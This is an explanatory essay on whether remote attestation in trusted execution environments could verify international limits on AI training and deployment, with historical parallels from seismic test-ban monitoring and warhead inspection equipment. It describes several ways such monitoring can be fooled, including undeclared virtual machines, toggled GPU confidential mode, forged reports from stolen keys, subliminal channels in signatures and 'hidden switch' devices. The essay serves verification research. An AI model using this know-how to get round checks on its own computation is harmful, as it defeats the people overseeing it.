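# Runtime attestation for verifying international limits on AI

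## What remote attestation proves, and what a limit on AI would need proved

Remote attestation is a procedure in which a computer uses a signed report to prove to a distant party what hardware and software it is running. Its uses so far are mostly commercial. A bank might block a machine that cannot show it is in a known good state, and a health service might withhold patient records from one. Both examples come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a general description of the procedure by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published it in January 2023.

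AI policy researchers have asked whether the same procedure could help states check on one another. Suppose two governments agree to limit how they train or use their most advanced AI systems. Each will want to know that the other is keeping to the limit, but neither will want to hand over its models, data or code. A signed report that identifies the software on a machine, and reveals nothing else about the work, might satisfy both wishes. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing AI development. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds such tools, so it has a stake in this. In this field, the prover is the state or company being checked, and the verifier is the state or body that checks it.

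### One attestation, step by step

The company that runs an ordinary rented server can read whatever its customers do there, because it controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones and manages their memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor, or a protected virtual machine running on it, that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. One common design encrypts data before it leaves the processor for the memory chips, so the hypervisor can move the data but not read it. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected one application at a time and needed specially written software. A newer kind, the confidential virtual machine, holds a whole operating system and its programs. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Gloria Z (2026) explains the hardware in plain terms in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving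 Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay that came out of a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

A customer who sends data to such a machine still needs to know that the TEE is real and that the right program is inside it. Attestation lets the customer check both. It starts at the factory, where the chip maker gives each chip its own secret key and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the chip's signatures. In the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind that performs most AI computation, NVIDIA burns the secret key into fuses on the chip. NVIDIA keeps the public key and issues a certificate for it, a signed statement that the key belongs to a device NVIDIA made.

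The next step comes when the machine starts up. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and in practice nobody can find two files that give the same string. Code in the chip's read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system, before handing control to it. The bootloader does the same to the core of the operating system, and the sequence can continue up to the application. In a typical design a special register accumulates the results. If *r* is the register's present value and *c* is the next component, the hardware replaces *r* with

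H(*r* ‖ H(*c*)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Software can add to this register but cannot set it to a value of its choosing, so a program that starts late cannot erase the trace of one that started early. The result is the measurement: a cryptographic hash of the software loaded, recorded by the hardware. Nothing measures the first link in the sequence. The verifier has to take that link on the manufacturer's word, and it forms part of the root of trust, the key and hardware on which belief in every later report finally rests.

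To request a report, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the prover cannot predict. The machine includes the nonce in the data it signs, so a valid signature shows that the machine signed the report after the request. Without the nonce, an operator could save one good report and resend it every day. A signed timestamp could serve the same purpose, but many TEEs have no reliable clock of their own. The nonce shows only that the signature is recent, and the measurement in the report may date from when the machine started, perhaps weeks earlier.

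Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* describes how TDX reports are signed and checked. The processor produces a record of the measurements, and a separate protected program on the same machine confirms that the record was made there and signs it. The signed record is the attestation report. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from that signature to Intel's own to confirm that a genuine Intel processor produced the report. It also checks that the nonce matches and that the processor's protective components are at an acceptable version, since researchers keep finding flaws in old ones. Intel's data on current versions and withdrawn certificates expire, so the verifier must renew them at least every 30 days.

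The last check compares the measurement with an expected hash, which the developer can publish. A more careful verifier would build the program from its source code and hash the result, but this works only if the same source always produces exactly the same program. Gloria Z notes that most software does not yet meet that condition.

A GPU has its own memory and identity, so a full check of an AI system needs evidence from both the main processor and the GPU. Intel runs a service that verifies the processor's evidence and passes the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's verifier. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what the GPU's evidence contains: the driver and firmware versions, the hardware model, whether secure boot and debugging are on, the nonce, and the results of various certificate checks. The list has no entry for the AI model on the chip or the task the chip is doing. Evidence about the model has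 to come from other software, which would hash the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and would itself need to appear in the main processor's measurement.

### What a valid report leaves open

If all the checks succeed, the verifier can conclude that a genuine chip signed the report after the request, and that the software with the reported hash was loaded on it. That may be nearly enough for a customer choosing where to send private data, but a state checking compliance with a treaty would need to find out three more things.

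Attestation alone does not prove that the software obeys the rule, because a hash identifies a program without describing what it does. Somebody has to read the code. Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes specifications for this technology, says in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a software hash "only becomes meaningful once tied to something real like an audit". *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) adds that attestation alone cannot rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors, in the TEE or in the programs it runs. The hash may also leave out settings that the operator chooses at launch. These settings can change what a program does, so two machines with the same measurement can behave differently. Gloria Z thinks that gaps of this kind are perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail. A flaw in the operating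 system could also let someone alter the software after start-up, when the measurement is already complete.

A report also provides no evidence about other machines, including other virtual machines on the same hardware. The hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine that runs a different model without monitoring, and the isolation that protects each machine prevents it from detecting the other. The host can also turn an H100 GPU's confidential mode on and off, so a GPU that produces a good report at noon can do unprotected work that evening.

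An attestation report also does not identify who hosts the machine or what surroundings it is in, as Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*. They propose using a number unique to each processor, which Intel's version of the report already carries in some form. A cloud company would publish the numbers of the processors in its data centres, and a customer could check for a match. This is a sensible fix for a customer who trusts the cloud company. In a treaty, however, the list would come from the prover, or from a company under the prover's laws, and the verifier would need inspectors or some other means to confirm it.

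### Evidence for three sample limits

Amodo gives three examples of claims that states might want to verify, and says that companies and governments still need to decide which claims matter most. Attestation could contribute much more to verifying some of these examples than others.

An agreement might require proof that a group of chips is running only inference, which means using a finished model, and no training, which means changing a model's weights. To prove that no chip in the group is training at any moment, the verifier would need a complete list of the chips and a report from each one showing that it runs software an auditor has read and found incapable of training. The verifier would also need some assurance about the time between reports and about any other virtual machine on the same hardware. Measurements from outside could help, since training and inference produce different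 patterns of electricity use and network traffic, though Gloria Z is unsure how much detail those signals can give. The line between inference and training is also unclear. In reinforcement learning, now a standard way of training, a model generates many answers and other software then adjusts the weights according to how the answers scored. The chips that generate the answers are doing inference, so an agreement would have to settle whether they count as training.

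Attestation is better suited to showing that the model being served is the one that passed agreed tests. During testing, a signed record would tie the results to a hash of the weights. When the model is later served, audited software in a TEE would hash the weights it loads and refuse any that do not match. As a precedent for the testing step, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Operators often compress weights before use, and a hash taken too early in the loading process, or without a fixed order for the numbers, could be the same for two models with quite different properties. If the model passed its tests with safety filters in place, the evidence has to cover the filters too. This evidence would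 apply to only one service, so verifying a rule that a state may serve *only* tested models would again require accounting for every other machine.

The third claim is that training follows agreed code and data. A single report at start-up cannot show this, because a large training run lasts for months and spreads over thousands of chips. The verifier would need signed execution records covering the whole run. These are signed statements that a given output or model came from given code, data and weights. The verifier could also use recomputation, repeating random segments of the run on machines it trusts and checking that the results approximately match. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover might construct plausible results for segments it never computed, so recomputation needs further tests alongside it. Checking the content of the data requires another method, because a hash only identifies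 which data were used. If the agreement bans certain biological sequences, for example, an agreed program has to search the data inside a protected environment and release only the answer.

### Declared and undeclared computation

Under all three limits, the prover has reported some work and may have left other work unreported. Baker and colleagues build their scheme on this division between declared and undeclared use. The scheme covers only large-scale activity, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months, partly to avoid intruding on small users. They reason that, within this scope, every use complies with the rule if every declared use complies and no undeclared use exists.

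Declared and undeclared computation each present the verifier with two problems. A declaration might be false, so the verifier has to confirm that the prover did the computation it reported. A declaration might also be true but describe a violation. For example, a state could openly report that it had deployed a model and hope that nobody noticed the missing approval. A prover could hide undeclared work inside a data centre that the verifier knows about, or run it in one that the verifier does not know about.

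Gloria Z describes much the same scheme as three tests of a set of declarations. The first is accuracy, meaning that the declared workloads ran as described, with the stated model and amount of computation. The second is compliance, meaning that those workloads followed the rule. The third is completeness, meaning that the declared workloads account for all the relevant computation, with nothing large left out. Completeness covers hidden work in both known and hidden buildings. Accuracy and completeness depend on each other, because a prover that exaggerates the size of its permitted work can use the difference to conceal other work.

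A prover that wants to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so Baker and colleagues estimate that the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the lowest of the chances along the separate routes. If a system would expose 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres (figures invented for illustration), its overall chance of detecting a violation is closer to 20%. They admit that this is a simplification, since a state could combine several small violations, and they suggest lower thresholds for each part as a safety margin.

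Attestation would help with some of these tasks more than others. Baker and colleagues think that records signed by the AI chips themselves could in principle establish accuracy, help test adherence and expose hidden work in known data centres. To expose hidden work, the chip would have to make permanent records that the prover could not delete or withhold. Chips with these features would give direct evidence of the code and data they handle, which a verifier could only infer from power meters and similar devices. But the verifier would receive no reports from chips in buildings it didn't know about. Baker and colleagues consider dealing with that case by using chips that block forbidden work altogether, which would rely even more on the hardware being secure. They also treat on-chip evidence as only one of six layers of verification, alongside devices that copy network traffic, sensors,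 whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

### From a dishonest cloud operator to a hostile state

Engineers designed commercial attestation to protect a customer from a prying administrator, another customer on the same computer, or a cloud company that cuts corners. Kleen and Reshetova write in *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification* that the main security goal of TDX is to remove the protected machine's need to trust its host. The chip maker is on the customer's side, and locked doors and cameras keep most people away from the hardware.

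Even in that setting, Intel and AMD do not promise to resist sophisticated physical attacks, so users have to trust the place where the machine stands, as Rezabek and colleagues observe. NVIDIA lists physical attacks among the threats that the H100 addresses, but it leaves the memory packaged with the GPU unencrypted because it considers that memory safe from "everyday physical attack tools". ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, judges that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. It advises anyone worried about such attacks to avoid shared machines run by providers they cannot trust.

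A treaty verifier cannot follow that advice. In arms control, the machines to be checked belong to the prover or its companies and are by definition on the prover's premises, behind its guards. A government can also bring far more money, skill and time to an attack than a dishonest technician can. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may decide to trust only devices in a secure place such as its own premises. Given physical access, published attacks have defeated current TEEs at modest cost.

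The other weak point is the chip maker, which every verifier has to trust. Anyone who holds a chip's key, or has the power to certify new keys, can in principle produce a valid report for any software without using a chip at all. Gloria Z regards this as the hardest part of the design to accept. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so if China were checking an American data centre, it would have to believe that the US government had never obtained a signing key from a company subject to US law. If the United States were checking a Chinese data centre full of the same chips, it could worry less about the keys but would still have to worry about what was done to the chips inside the building. If the chips were made in China, the United States would be the side with more reason to worry about the keys.

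Researchers disagree about whether anyone can fix this. Baker and colleagues suggest that manufacturers disclose their designs, that inspectors examine samples of chips, and that tamper-evident cameras watch the machines. They add that manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws after manufacture. Replacing 4 million GPUs, about as many as NVIDIA shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost some $120 billion at $30,000 each. Gloria Z is more hopeful, because commercial demand for private AI services pays for much of the same engineering and several projects now publish their chip designs. But Z concedes that a company gains little from defending its product against a government, and that the root of trust has no settled solution. In its June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board accepts that confidential computing already makes some forms of verification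 possible, but doubts that its confidentiality would hold against every state. The board found no consensus among experts on hardware-based verification between states more generally. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

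## Signed data from seismic stations on another state's territory

Arms-control negotiators were arguing about unattended machines on a rival's territory in the early 1960s, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers outside a country could often detect an underground explosion inside it, but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union suspected that they would spy. According to TIME's *World test ban chronology*, the United States had suggested 20 inspections, and the Soviet Union offered three in August 1960 but withdrew the offer in November 1961.

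In September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a large network of automatic seismic stations at the Pugwash conference, an unofficial meeting of scientists. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), sealed equipment would record tremors with no staff present, and an international authority would periodically collect the "black boxes" and analyse the records. The Soviet Union offered to accept three stations on its territory. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy welcomed the idea but replied that American scientists thought it would take many more than two or three. Hansard (1962) records the British government's further reservation that the stations could not identify every tremor, so some inspections would still be necessary.

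The two sides met ten times in January 1963. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, the Soviet delegates provided a list of 73 permanent seismic stations. The Americans provided a list of proposed sites for automatic stations in the Soviet Union, and data on noise levels at sites the United States had suggested. The Soviet side ended the talks on 31 January. The positions soon hardened at three against seven, both for inspections a year and for automatic stations.

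In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, argued that the boxes would add little to what American instruments could already detect and would complicate the system, so the United States could accept three or drop them. For the inspections, he suggested accepting Khrushchev's three a year for the whole country, counted as 15 over five years, and asking for another ten over the same period in the Kurile Islands alone. About 73% of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kuriles and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. Nothing came of the suggestion, and the treaty signed later in 1963 left out underground tests.

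### Daley's three warnings

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, begins with this dispute and draws three warnings for AI from arms control. Daley imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. AI companies and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A joint secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

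Daley, following the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, warns that access which reassures one state exposes the other. The problem is mild for missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, and severe for biological weapons, because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Daley places AI computing in between, because a large cluster of chips is hard to hide but may serve both commercial products and military programs. The 1963 record supports this warning, but it also shows that how much an inspection exposes depends on what else is at the site. Wiesner's plan relied on most of the ambiguous earthquakes and most of the Soviet secrets being in different places. A cluster that mixes permitted and secret work is therefore a bad case.

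Daley also warns that better monitoring can make spying easier. A series of harmless-looking attestations might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the data and analyse them again with later AI systems. A state that fears this will release less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. This is plausible, but Daley cites no case of it from arms control, and seismic monitoring is weak support for it. The network that now monitors for nuclear tests shares its data with all states that have signed the treaty, and 22 states have agreements to use the data for tsunami warnings. Most of what seismic data reveal beyond explosions is useful to everyone. Data on a rival's computing could be far more sensitive, so the warning needs support from reasoning about AI.

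Following the historian of verification Nancy Gallagher, Daley argues that instruments can show how much doubt remains, but politicians decide how much is acceptable. FAS reported that the American demand for inspections fell from 20 in 1960 to between eight and ten in January 1963. It fell again to seven in February. Seismology had improved since 1960, but it is very unlikely to have improved enough in a month to explain the last reduction. Something similar happened between 1982 and 1990, when the two superpowers renegotiated how to verify two treaties that limited nuclear explosions. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then called them a fatal flaw.

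Daley's main claim is that these problems reinforce one another. States that fear spying restrict access, which leaves doubt. Opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand more access, and the demand revives the fear of spying. The test-ban talks followed this pattern for years, but states also found ways out of it. In 1963 they banned the tests that did not need inspectors and left the rest for later, and the talks that ended in 1990 produced new verification procedures. Panda's (2026) essay on the lessons of nuclear verification for AI, *Trust, but P(verify)*, puts avoiding worst-case thinking first. Daley wants joint technical testing to begin before governments fix their positions. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the test-ban treaty, though Daley thinks that would be too long for AI.

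Daley's main technical requirement is "filterability", meaning that the inspected state should be able to check what the monitoring equipment collects, keeps and passes on. Daley says it is conjecture whether this can be done for AI computing against a hostile state. Engineers had worked out much of how to do it for seismic data by the 1980s.

### Data that the host can read but not forge

Suppose that one state, the monitor, has a seismic station on the territory of another, the host, and the host controls the channel that carries its data out. The monitor needs to know that the host has not altered a reading, invented one, or sent an old one again. The host needs to know that the monitor's device sends only seismic readings. Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

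A station could protect its readings from forgery by adding an agreed pattern to each one and encrypting the whole with a secret key. Without the key, the host state could not compose a false message that decrypted to show the pattern. But the host also could not read the real messages, which might contain intercepted radio signals or reports from a spy, so it would not let them leave the country.

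Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, describes the alternative, called authentication without secrecy. The host receives the means to decrypt each message, compares it with what the station should be sending, and only then forwards it. In a small example, each message is a 48-bit reading followed by 16 zeros. There are 2⁶⁴ possible encrypted messages of that length, and 2⁴⁸ of them decrypt to something that ends in 16 zeros. A host that tries to forge a message by guessing therefore succeeds with probability

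2⁴⁸ / 2⁶⁴ = 2⁻¹⁶,

or one in 65,536. A longer pattern would make the chance as small as the monitor liked.

The host needs a key that lets it read messages but not forge them. In older ciphers the same key does both, so the monitor would have to withhold it until each message had gone out, and the host would have to trust the monitor in the meantime. Public-key cryptography uses one key to encrypt and a different one to decrypt. The host can hold the decryption key from the start and read every message before it goes out, but it cannot work out the encryption key and so cannot forge messages. Most present-day systems send the data in readable form with a digital signature attached, which has the same effect.

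Public-key signatures also help settle disputes between the two states. If the states share a single key, either could have written any message, so a neutral judge who sees a suspicious reading cannot tell whether the host tested a bomb or the monitor made up the evidence. With a public-key signature, anyone who has the public key can confirm that the message came from the holder of the private key. This is one reason Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key methods for a treaty with many members.

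A suspicious host could still object that the monitor built the station and may have kept a copy of the private key. Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) addresses this by linking two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it supplied. Nobody can then forge a message undetected unless all the parties conspire. Commercial attestation has no such arrangement, so everyone has to trust the chip maker.

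### Messages hidden in signatures

Simmons also found a flaw in this approach, which is that the signatures can themselves carry messages. In *The history of subliminal channels*, Simmons (1998) traces the discovery to a 1978 American plan to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The plan required messages with signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge.

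Many signature methods allow more than one valid signature for the same message. If there are two, the sender can use the first to mean "no" and the second to mean "yes". The host decrypts the message, finds exactly the expected text and a valid signature, and has no grounds for complaint, but a receiver who knows the secret can read the choice. Simmons called this a subliminal channel and showed that detecting it could be as hard as breaking the cipher.

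In the first version, hiding *l* bits reduced the protection against forgery from *r* bits to *r* − *l*. In the example of the 16 zeros, one hidden bit would raise a forger's chance from one in 65,536 to one in 32,768. Some later signature methods have enough spare space to hide a message without reducing this protection, and the hidden message can then be as long as the open one.

Ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000, so a very small leak could have defeated the purpose of the missile plan. The United States never used the plan, though Simmons gave high cost as the reason, according to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018).

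A state that ran its AI on foreign chips would have a similar worry about attestation reports, because the chip maker designed the part that signs them and could have made it hide information in the signatures. A signature is far too short to hold a model's weights, but it could hold a few facts about what the machine is doing. The state could close this channel by insisting on a signature method that allows exactly one valid signature for each message, but it would still have to consider other channels, such as the timing of the reports.

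### How the test-ban network protects its data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 and 187 states have signed it, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have all ratified it. A preparatory commission in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO, already runs the treaty's monitoring network. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 293 certified stations at the end of 2025, out of a planned 321. Of the certified stations, 155 are seismic, and the others detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere or sample the air for radioactive material. When complete, the network will also include 16 laboratories, and 89 countries will host some part of it.

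Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how stations sign their data. A security token at the station generates a private key and a public key. The public key goes to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate that the data centre in Vienna and the national data centres can look up. The station signs each block of data, and the centres check the signature. The Vienna centre does not use data whose signature fails this check to detect events. Commands sent to a station, such as an order to recalibrate, also need signatures, so that nobody can secretly adjust an instrument remotely.

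Signatures do not protect the instrument itself. In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, Draelos also called for protecting the sensors against tampering. In the system Sandia describes, the equipment sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that detects intruders and reports to Vienna. Analysts also look for sudden changes in a station's background noise and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network.

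The host is more involved than in Simmons's original problem. It pays for the upkeep and physical security of auxiliary seismic stations, which make up more than a third of the certified total, and local operators look after the equipment. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, a three-day course in April 2026, taught operators to generate keys and install certificates. In the same month, CTBTO's *Public Key Infrastructure Replacement, Migration, and managed Support Services* (2026) invited companies to replace the organisation's system for managing keys and certificates. If a treaty lasts for decades, some of its cryptography will stop being secure while the treaty is still in force. A mathematician broke one of the two signature methods in Simmons's 1985 paper within a week of the conference where Simmons presented it.

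The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has to protect its equipment in the nuclear plants it inspects. Between inspectors' visits, cameras watch storage ponds and other sensitive places. The newer cameras sign their images, and their housings show damage if anyone opens them. Inspectors also put seals on containers and doors. An electronic seal sends light through a loop of optical fibre and records when someone opens the loop. An older type of metal seal has unique marks inside its cap, which the agency compares with an earlier photograph. A determined host can still open a sealed container, but has to expect that the next inspector will notice.

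### Seismometers and chips

Simmons's 1988 article assumes that a suitable sensor already exists and that the only opportunity to cheat is in handling the data, an assumption that matters a great deal for AI. This is a fair simplification for a seismometer, because the event it senses is outside the station and the host cannot easily fake it. A host can try to muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, or it can interfere with the instrument. But waves from a large explosion also reach stations in other countries, so a false reading at one station would have to agree with the readings at all the others.

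An attestation report describes the machine that produces it, and the host runs that machine. A host with the chip's key could sign a false report, so the sensor itself is in doubt. No second chip observes the same computation from a distance. Power meters, network taps and recomputation could provide some of the cross-checking that neighbouring stations provide in seismology, but someone would have to set them up at each site.

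Seismic monitoring also has wider coverage than runtime attestation. A few hundred stations can monitor the whole planet for nuclear tests because seismic waves cross borders, so the testing state does not have to cooperate. Chips that report their own activity cannot detect undeclared computation elsewhere because it sends them no comparable signal.

Missing data are also easier to tolerate in seismology. The links between the stations and Vienna were available 96.6% of the time in 2025, below the target of 99.5%, mostly because of long power cuts and maintenance at some sites. If one station stops sending data, others will probably still record a large explosion. But when a cluster of AI chips stops reporting for a week, the verifier loses its evidence about that week, so an AI agreement would have to specify in advance whether such a gap counts as a fault or a violation.

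Two parts of the seismic design would carry over well to AI chips. The host state can read all the data that leaves a station, and a state could likewise read any attestation report it sends. The test-ban network also relies on certificates managed through an international organisation, whereas today's AI chips depend on certificates from their manufacturers. A treaty body could issue its own certificates for AI chips, but it would still need a reason to believe that each key was inside a chip that reports accurately and that nobody else had a copy.

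## Warhead inspection equipment that both sides had to trust

The host of a seismic station can show the monitoring side all of the station's data, because ground tremors are rarely secret. Nuclear warheads are a harder case. According to *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), treaties that verify only missiles and other delivery systems leave large stockpiles of surplus warheads in place. If a treaty limited the warheads themselves, a state would have to show that each object it offered for dismantling was a real warhead, not a dummy.

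All warheads contain radioactive material, so an inspector could check them by measuring gamma rays and neutrons. But the readings also depend on how much plutonium or uranium is inside, which isotopes it contains and how the parts fit together. Nuclear states guard these facts closely, and an expert could use the full readings to reconstruct much of the design. Sharing the readings could also break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons.

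Since around 1990, laboratories have worked on information barriers, devices that measure something secret and show the inspector only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. Inside a closed box, a detector takes the full reading and a computer compares it with agreed criteria. A green or red light then shows the inspector the result.

Certification is the host's process for making sure that the inspection equipment reveals nothing secret. Authentication is the inspector's process for making sure that the equipment works as specified and that nobody has altered it to give false results. These aims conflict in practice. An inspector would like to take the equipment apart after it has measured a warhead, but the host will refuse because it may then hold secrets.

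Ordinary testing cannot assure an inspector that the equipment is trustworthy. In *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, a 2007 Sandia presentation, Tolk warns that performance tests will not find a "hidden switch", a feature that makes equipment behave correctly during tests and give altered results in real use. Princeton researcher Alexander Glaser says in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". To trust an information barrier's result about a warhead, the inspector therefore needs reason to trust the barrier's electronics and software.

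### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked together from 1996 to 2002 on ways for the agency to monitor plutonium and uranium that the two countries had removed from their weapons programmes, even while the material was still in a secret form. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the participants considered verifying that the objects were warheads or warhead parts, but chose the easier task of accepting secret forms of material without establishing where they came from. They also looked for an instrument that physically could not pick up secrets, and turned to information barriers when they could not find one.

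The equipment had to determine whether a sealed container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade (a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1), and whether there was more of it than an agreed mass. A gamma-ray detector would check the first two, and combining its data with a neutron count would give the mass. Checking agreed properties like these is called the attribute approach. The alternative, the template approach, compares each item with a recording from a warhead the inspector already believes to be genuine.

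*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the planned system, the AVNG. Its computers would have no hard drives. The software would be stored in read-only memory, and the secret readings in memory that loses its contents without power. If anyone opened the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate "security watchdog" would cut the power.

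The AVNG would have two modes. In open mode, the inspector could see all the readings from a non-secret sample and compare them with its known contents. In secure mode, the inspector would see only the lights. To give inspectors a reason to think the machine behaved the same way in both modes, the design kept the measuring computer from receiving any information about which mode was in use. A second computer controlled the display and security, and it could receive data from the measuring computer but not send any back.

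American laboratories demonstrated two prototypes, in 1999 and 2000. At the 2000 demonstration, described in *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, Russian visitors chose which sample the system should measure again and then examined the equipment. Some intermittent faults in the prototypes appeared only in secure mode, when the engineers could not see diagnostic information, and took a long time to trace. Langner and colleagues suggested a separate display that would show error codes only to the host, through a one-way link so that the host could not use it to interfere.

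The project ended in 2002, after support had weakened in both the Bush and Putin administrations. Its working group reported finding no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. That seems optimistic, since VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014) records Shea naming authentication of the equipment as unresolved. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) explains that if the IAEA supplied a machine, the American or Russian hosts would examine it by undisclosed methods. They might then reject it without giving a reason, or never return it. If they accepted it, the agency would have to make sure they had not changed anything. The three parties agreed that they would have to design, build and test the equipment together, but the project ended before they could.

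American and Russian scientists continued the work without the IAEA. A Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov built the AVNG with American money, and the two sides tested it there over three days in June 2009. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, reports that the Americans sat in a conference room in an open area while Russian operators ran the machine in a secure one. Each afternoon the Americans watched a video of the morning's work. To check that the video was genuine, they telephoned the operators and asked them to smile and wave at the camera. They also handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in the recording.

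The operators measured plutonium samples with certified contents. A 3.5 kg sample with an isotope ratio of 0.07 turned on all three green lights. The operators also measured an imitation source that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. For one measurement, they filled in the groove that marked a container as non-secret, so that the machine treated it as secret. The lights were correct every time, and the system shut itself down when the operators opened a door or cut the power.

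These results are good evidence that the design works when everyone is honest, but weaker evidence that it would expose cheating. The Americans had studied the plans for years and chose some of the tests, but they never entered the room. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, in *AVNG Authentication Features*, accept that authentication generally will not give absolute confidence and depends on many partial measures. The IAEA would also have had to authenticate the machine for itself before using it.

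### The UK–Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007, the first in which a state without nuclear weapons helped to develop such equipment. They also rehearsed inspections, with one country playing a fictional nuclear power, Torland, and the other a fictional non-nuclear state, Luvania. Norway played Torland in 2008 and 2009, and the British were the inspectors (Reistad 2016, *Disarmament Verification*). The two countries swapped roles in 2010, when Norwegians visited a site belonging to Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment.

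The 2010 visit went badly for the inspectors, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). The hosts had instructions to put security first and would not provide building plans, so the inspectors could not tell whether there were routes by which someone might remove material. The hosts also refused to explain how the containers were made, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals or radiation detector would work on the containers, or whether the hosts could fool the detector. Fire and explosives rules restricted the inspectors further, and they left unsure which part of the dismantling process they had seen. An information barrier would not have helped with most of these problems, because the inspectors knew too little about its surroundings to interpret its green light.

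The two countries built an information barrier together. An early version detected cobalt-60, which was a diplomatically harmless choice because it is not a weapons material. A later version checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above a threshold. The team tried it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014. They also wrote the software in both a high-level programming language and assembly code, which is much closer to the processor's own instructions. They wanted to find out whether one was easier to authenticate.

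Norway and the United Kingdom call the result a research tool. They had tested it in a laboratory on samples with known contents, but had not settled how to interpret a pass or fail from an unknown object in a working weapons facility. They concluded that no single technique would be enough, and that a verification system would have to combine many elements, each of which might be weak alone.

### Ways to share control of the equipment

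Joint design lets both sides remove unnecessary functions and learn what every part should do, but it does not prove that the finished machine matches the drawings. Tolk recommends supplementing it with "blind buys", in which the parties buy parts anonymously so that an adversary cannot plant altered ones. The parties can then use X-rays and microscopes to compare the parts with a trusted copy.

Random selection lets an inspector check the equipment even though the host won't let anyone inspect a used machine. The host presents several identical units. Before any of them measures a warhead, the inspector must pick one for the measurement and another to take home and dismantle. A host that has altered the units risks discovery, and a host that has altered only a few cannot be sure that one of them will do the measuring. According to a presentation by the UK government (2012), the British hosts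 in the 2010 exercise insisted on supplying and operating the equipment themselves but agreed to a form of random selection.

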